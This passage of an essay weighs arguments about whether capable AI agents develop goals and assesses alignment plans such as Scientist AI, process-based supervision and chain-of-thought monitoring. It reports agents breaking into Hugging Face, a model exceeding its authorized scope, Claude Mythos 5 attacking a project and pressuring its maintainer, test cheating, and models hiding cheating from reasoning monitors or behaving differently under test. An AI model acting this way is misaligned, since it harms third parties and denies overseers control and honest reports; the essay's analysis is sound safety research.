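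Hägele and colleagues make one exception, which fits Christiano's view. They think the objectives in their own tasks were well chosen, but they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the gap between the rewarded goal and the intended one will come to account for most of the error as models improve.

### Looking inside an agent with a goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in text-based mazes, one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

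Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short paths, one containing a useless key, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. The researchers guess that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

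They also trained small decoders to read the model's internal activity. These recovered a rough map of the maze, with the model's position and the goal in about the right places, and they predicted some of the coming moves. Just before the model started reasoning, one decoder predicted all five of the next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% on average would have been right on the decoded map. So a tester who watched only the model's behavior could mistake errors in its map of the maze for a weak goal.

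The prompt set the goal, as Turner and Christiano would expect. But the model also did some planning of its own and had an unprompted attraction to keys, so at least a little of the agency came from inside it, which counts against the strict form of Turner's view. The attraction is far from wanting in Soares's sense, since the study doesn't show the model overcoming obstacles to get useless keys. The experiment also doesn't test his claim about surprises, because the model could see the whole maze throughout. Editing the model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves, so the plans decoded from that activity may not drive them.

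### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR then investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The break-in alone is consistent with both Soares's account and Christiano's. Soares expects capable agents to push past barriers on the way to a target that nobody intended, and Christiano would expect much the same from agents that wanted reward or something close to it. The agents' motive would better distinguish the two accounts. An interest in how the evaluation was scored would point towards Christiano's, though an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment would also have a reason to find out what counted as completing it. The incident counts against Turner's expectation only if nothing in the prompts or the scaffold pushed the agents towards Hugging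 Face.

OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when its task is hard or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If greater ability inevitably brought more overstepping, the newer model should have done worse. The result favors Christiano's view that people can test for unwanted behavior and change it, at least on a test that the developer designed after seeing the problem. It counts against Soares only as far as the model behaves the same way outside tests, because a model with a goal of its own could have a reason to behave well while it thinks someone is watching.

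The second incident involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July test in which the model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The attack gives Soares's claim some support. His critics had asked whether an AI that copes with ordinary obstacles would also push past people, and this one did. But the model was working within a test scenario with its cyber safeguards off, and the attack doesn't show that it had a lasting goal of its own. Christiano's question about what it would do with a different assignment remains open.

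## Judging research plans that rely on useful AI without goals

Soares names no research plan in his post, and his only advice is the warning in its last sentence. In the comments, readers worked out what this would mean for particular plans, and Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025.

In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Byrnes listed three ways things could go well even if long tasks require an AI to want things. The AI could have a strong enough competing desire, such as a desire to act with integrity. Developers could design its desire to finish the task so that betrayal never becomes attractive, even in situations unlike training. Or people could keep humans in the loop instead of building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. Most plans that people defend rely on at least one of these.

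### Oracles and the Scientist AI

The LessWrong user Linch argued that an AI far better than people at prediction could do well on long-horizon tasks without wanting anything. It could provide the design of a fusion power plant, explain how to get the materials and manage the project, and do nothing more. Linch added that such an AI can't alter its training data to suit its later goals, so it isn't obvious why training would favor having any. The exception would be an AI whose answers got people to make the world easier to predict.

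If Soares is right, the written design will fail at the first surprise it didn't cover, or people will keep coming back for the next step and the oracle will end up steering the project. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, worried in a comment that designing the plant would take the same kind of thinking about obstacles as building it. Eli Tyre replied by distinguishing planning from design done in one pass. An experienced engineer can sketch a sound footbridge without trying and discarding dozens, and an AI with that kind of skill needn't contain anything that keeps returning to a target. This is plausible for footbridges, which engineers have built many times, but less so for a fusion power plant, because there are no working ones to learn from.

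The main current version of the oracle plan is Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. They argued that forming hypotheses and designing experiments don't require human-like agency. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded that year, is developing the idea.

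LawZero's plan centers on a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Two features are supposed to keep the Predictor free of goals. First, its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Second, its training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training does not encourage the Predictor to do the same, because it gets no credit for events it brings about.

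Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group possible Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. If training could make them a million times more common, the bound would be 100%, which rules nothing out.

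The argument therefore depends on R and C being small, and nobody can compute either one directly. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause the harm in question. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But if a single flaw, such as a blind spot for flattery, caused all of them, the chance would be that of the flaw, which might be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, so the tiny number is only an illustration, and how rare coordinated errors are remains an open question.

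Bengio and colleagues also respond to the objection that a useful AI has to run experiments and adapt. They put the agency in people or in scaffold code that people can inspect, while the Predictor only answers questions. Soares had said that an oracle consulted at every step would itself need aligning. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, since they are trying to align the Predictor through its training. However, their safety argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, which matter most for long tasks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as current research.

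The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the plan has CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany. But in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction, and its main assumptions have yet to be tested.

### Rating the steps instead of the result

Process-based supervision still uses an agent but changes what developers reward. In Greenblatt's example, an AI works towards a six-month objective, but its only training comes from people rating one-hour stretches of its work. The raters judge whether each stretch looks like a sensible thing to do, and the AI gets no reward for how the project turns out.

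The plan assumes that people can recognize a good hour's work. If they can, only the raters need to keep the long-run target in mind, and the AI only needs to care about the current hour. If Soares is right, an AI trained this way would perform worse than one trained on the final result. Suppose the best move in week 3 is a tedious redesign that doesn't help until month 5. A rater who doesn't see the point will mark it down, and the AI will learn not to do it. Training on the final result would have taught the AI to do the redesign, along with anything else that happened to produce good results. Greenblatt accepted that the method might reduce performance somewhat. The size of the loss depends on the task, and a lab could measure it by training two agents on the same work, rewarding one for each hour's work and the other for the final result.

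Byrnes thinks the idea is sound in principle as a way of building wants that don't generalize to betrayal, but he is skeptical about putting it into practice. In their work on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues object to any training that rewards an AI for its effect on the people evaluating it, and hourly ratings do this. An AI could learn to make each hour look good. The method doesn't remove this danger, though it is smaller than the danger of a hidden six-month plan, because the AI gains less by deceiving a rater for an hour.

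Developers have mostly moved the other way. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that reinforcement learning has become "a much bigger deal" since 2022. Much of it rewards results that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Leike lists warning signs in the early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on test cases. A lab relying on process-based supervision would have to give up a method its competitors use and accept whatever disadvantage that brings.

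### Models with no goals of their own

porby would rather start from a goal-agnostic model and get useful work out of it by telling it what to do. On this plan a long task does need a target, as Soares says, but the target comes from the prompt and disappears with it.

Bengio and colleagues are less sure than porby that training a model only to predict text will keep it free of goals, because a model that learns to imitate people may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. porby's two conditions help show where they disagree. A model that plays a self-preserving character when the text calls for one still has no unconditional preference for surviving, so it meets the first condition. But it fails the second, which concerns resisting correction, if it plays such characters often and skilfully enough. Sampling the model's responses to ordinary requests would give some idea of how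 often it plays them, though a small sample could easily miss a rare character.

Nathan Helm-Burger replied that people would be tempted to add goals to such a model, because a user who has to approve every step will sooner or later want it to continue without asking. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued more broadly that people will build agency into models because agents are useful, whether or not training on long tasks produces wanting by itself.

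Events since then support Herd. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to their book, that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because users want them and investors are excited about them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

But Herd's point only partly undermines porby's plan. Even if its competitors build agents with goals, a lab that keeps its own model free of goals could use it to study or monitor those agents. And people who add a goal on purpose know that it is there. Herd's point does rule out plans that rely on the whole industry to avoid adding goals because goal-free models would be safer. Byrnes's third way out, not building autonomous systems with long-term goals, faces the same difficulty, and he acknowledges the economic pressure against it.

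### Agents whose reasoning people can read

Kokotajlo accepts that capable agents will want things. He hopes they will plan in a chain of thought that people can read, so that someone notices a bad goal before the agent is powerful enough to act on it. This plan could work even if Soares is right about wanting, but only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent's behavior. Readable reasoning could also help with Byrnes's hope for an AI that wants to act with integrity alongside its other goals, because someone has to check which desire prevails when the two conflict.

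Greenblatt's caveat about heavy reinforcement learning applies here too. If terse or misleading text earns at least as much reward as honest text, training does not keep the text honest.

Research on the chain of thought has since given both of them some support. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning generally catches more cheating than one that sees only its actions. But models often don't mention in their reasoning things that influenced their answers, and when developers punish a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to cheat without writing about it. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that they behave differently when they recognize one. A clean chain of thought in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

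Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies will themselves undermine the method of reading an AI's reasoning. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they imagine a young AI that regularly tells its operators it will betray them when it matures. The company blames "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and trains the AI to stop mentioning it. The example suggests that a lab relying on an agent's reasoning should not use training to change what that reasoning says, even when it is embarrassing.

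### Having AI do the alignment research

If aligning very capable AI is too hard for people, perhaps a somewhat less capable AI could work out how to do it. OpenAI had a team for this, called superalignment, which has since broken up. Yudkowsky and Soares say the idea now seems central to Anthropic's strategy.

They have two objections. The first follows fairly directly from Soares's original claim. Alignment has resisted decades of effort, and solving it would mean understanding a lot more about how intelligence works. That is clearly a long-horizon task, and they think an AI able to do it would already be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". The second is that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Developers who reject every plan with a visible flaw will end up with one too complicated for them to find the flaws in. Noticing that the AI is proposing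 bad plans to its own advantage wouldn't make it stop.

Leike is the plan's most prominent current defender. He argues that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" because developers are doing fairly well with existing models. If they can trust a model that falls a little short of superintelligence, they can have it do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that summarized his argument, calls this the best hope but says it will work only if today's alignment is deep rather than shallow and there is a "golden middle" where an AI is simple enough to align and still smart enough to help.

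*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, proposes an easier way to reach that middle. In its plan, people only have to align an AI that isn't much smarter than they are. That AI can then build a slightly more capable successor that is still trustworthy, and so on. This makes each step easier but adds steps. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, ten would all go well about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99%, it would be about 90%. The argument works best if each new AI is better than the last at checking its successor, so that the odds improve with each handover.

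The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a different doubt about the golden middle. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he supports using AI for safety research but doesn't expect a clear gap in time between AI that can do expert-level research by itself and AI that is generally as capable as people. Researchers might therefore have little time to use the first kind before the second arrives.

A 2026 Anthropic study provides some direct evidence on a small version of the task. Anthropic had AI agents research ways to reduce ten common failures in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' methods improved safety scores without making the models less capable, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit of behavior over several turns of conversation.

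This counts against the objection in its broadest form, since AI can evidently do some useful alignment research without solving the whole problem. It is much weaker evidence against the objection that people can't tell good answers from bad, because the researchers had benchmarks for each failure and could see whether a method worked. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would stay loyal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, but couldn't do this reliably with a system smarter than themselves. So the plan looks reasonable for research whose results people can check, but it is a gamble when they have to take an AI's word for the results.

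### Checking a plan before relying on it

A researcher can find out how exposed a plan is to Soares's argument by writing down four things.

1. The longest task the plan needs. If the AI only has to do jobs of an hour or so, with few surprises, Soares's claim hardly applies.
2. Where the target comes from. It might be a prompt, scaffold code, human ratings or a reward for results, and some plans have more than one source.
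3. Who can change the target, and whether anyone has tried changing it halfway through a task.
4. The result that would make the researcher drop the plan. It helps to choose this before seeing any results, because almost any result can be explained away afterwards.

Suppose a laboratory wants to use the Scientist AI in a two-year search for a new antibiotic. The longest task is the whole search, in which each experiment depends on the results so far. The Predictor answers one question at a time rather than taking on the whole search, and the scaffold and the laboratory's staff keep the project going from one result to the next.

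Whoever writes the scaffold sets the target, a compound that kills the bacteria without harming the patient. Any learned component that chooses which databases to search or which simulations to run could introduce a second target. Bengio and colleagues require developers to score such a component on whether it improves predictions, and never on its effects in the world. The staff can change the target by editing the scaffold, and they could test this by switching to a different bacterium after a month and checking whether the suggested experiments still favor the old one.

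For the last item, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their own argument by training many Predictors, grouping them by training score and searching each group for ones that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, but they acknowledge that finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them.

The laboratory should also set a limit on how far it will let the system fall behind an ordinary agent. If the search goes slowly, someone will suggest rewarding the Predictor for proposing experiments that succeed. The design allows the laboratory to add the results to the data for the next Predictor, but rewarding success would bring back the pressure towards goals that it was meant to exclude. Soares would expect the laboratory to face this choice. If the system can't stay within the limit without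 such rewards, the laboratory should drop the plan, because using the rewards would mean training an agent.
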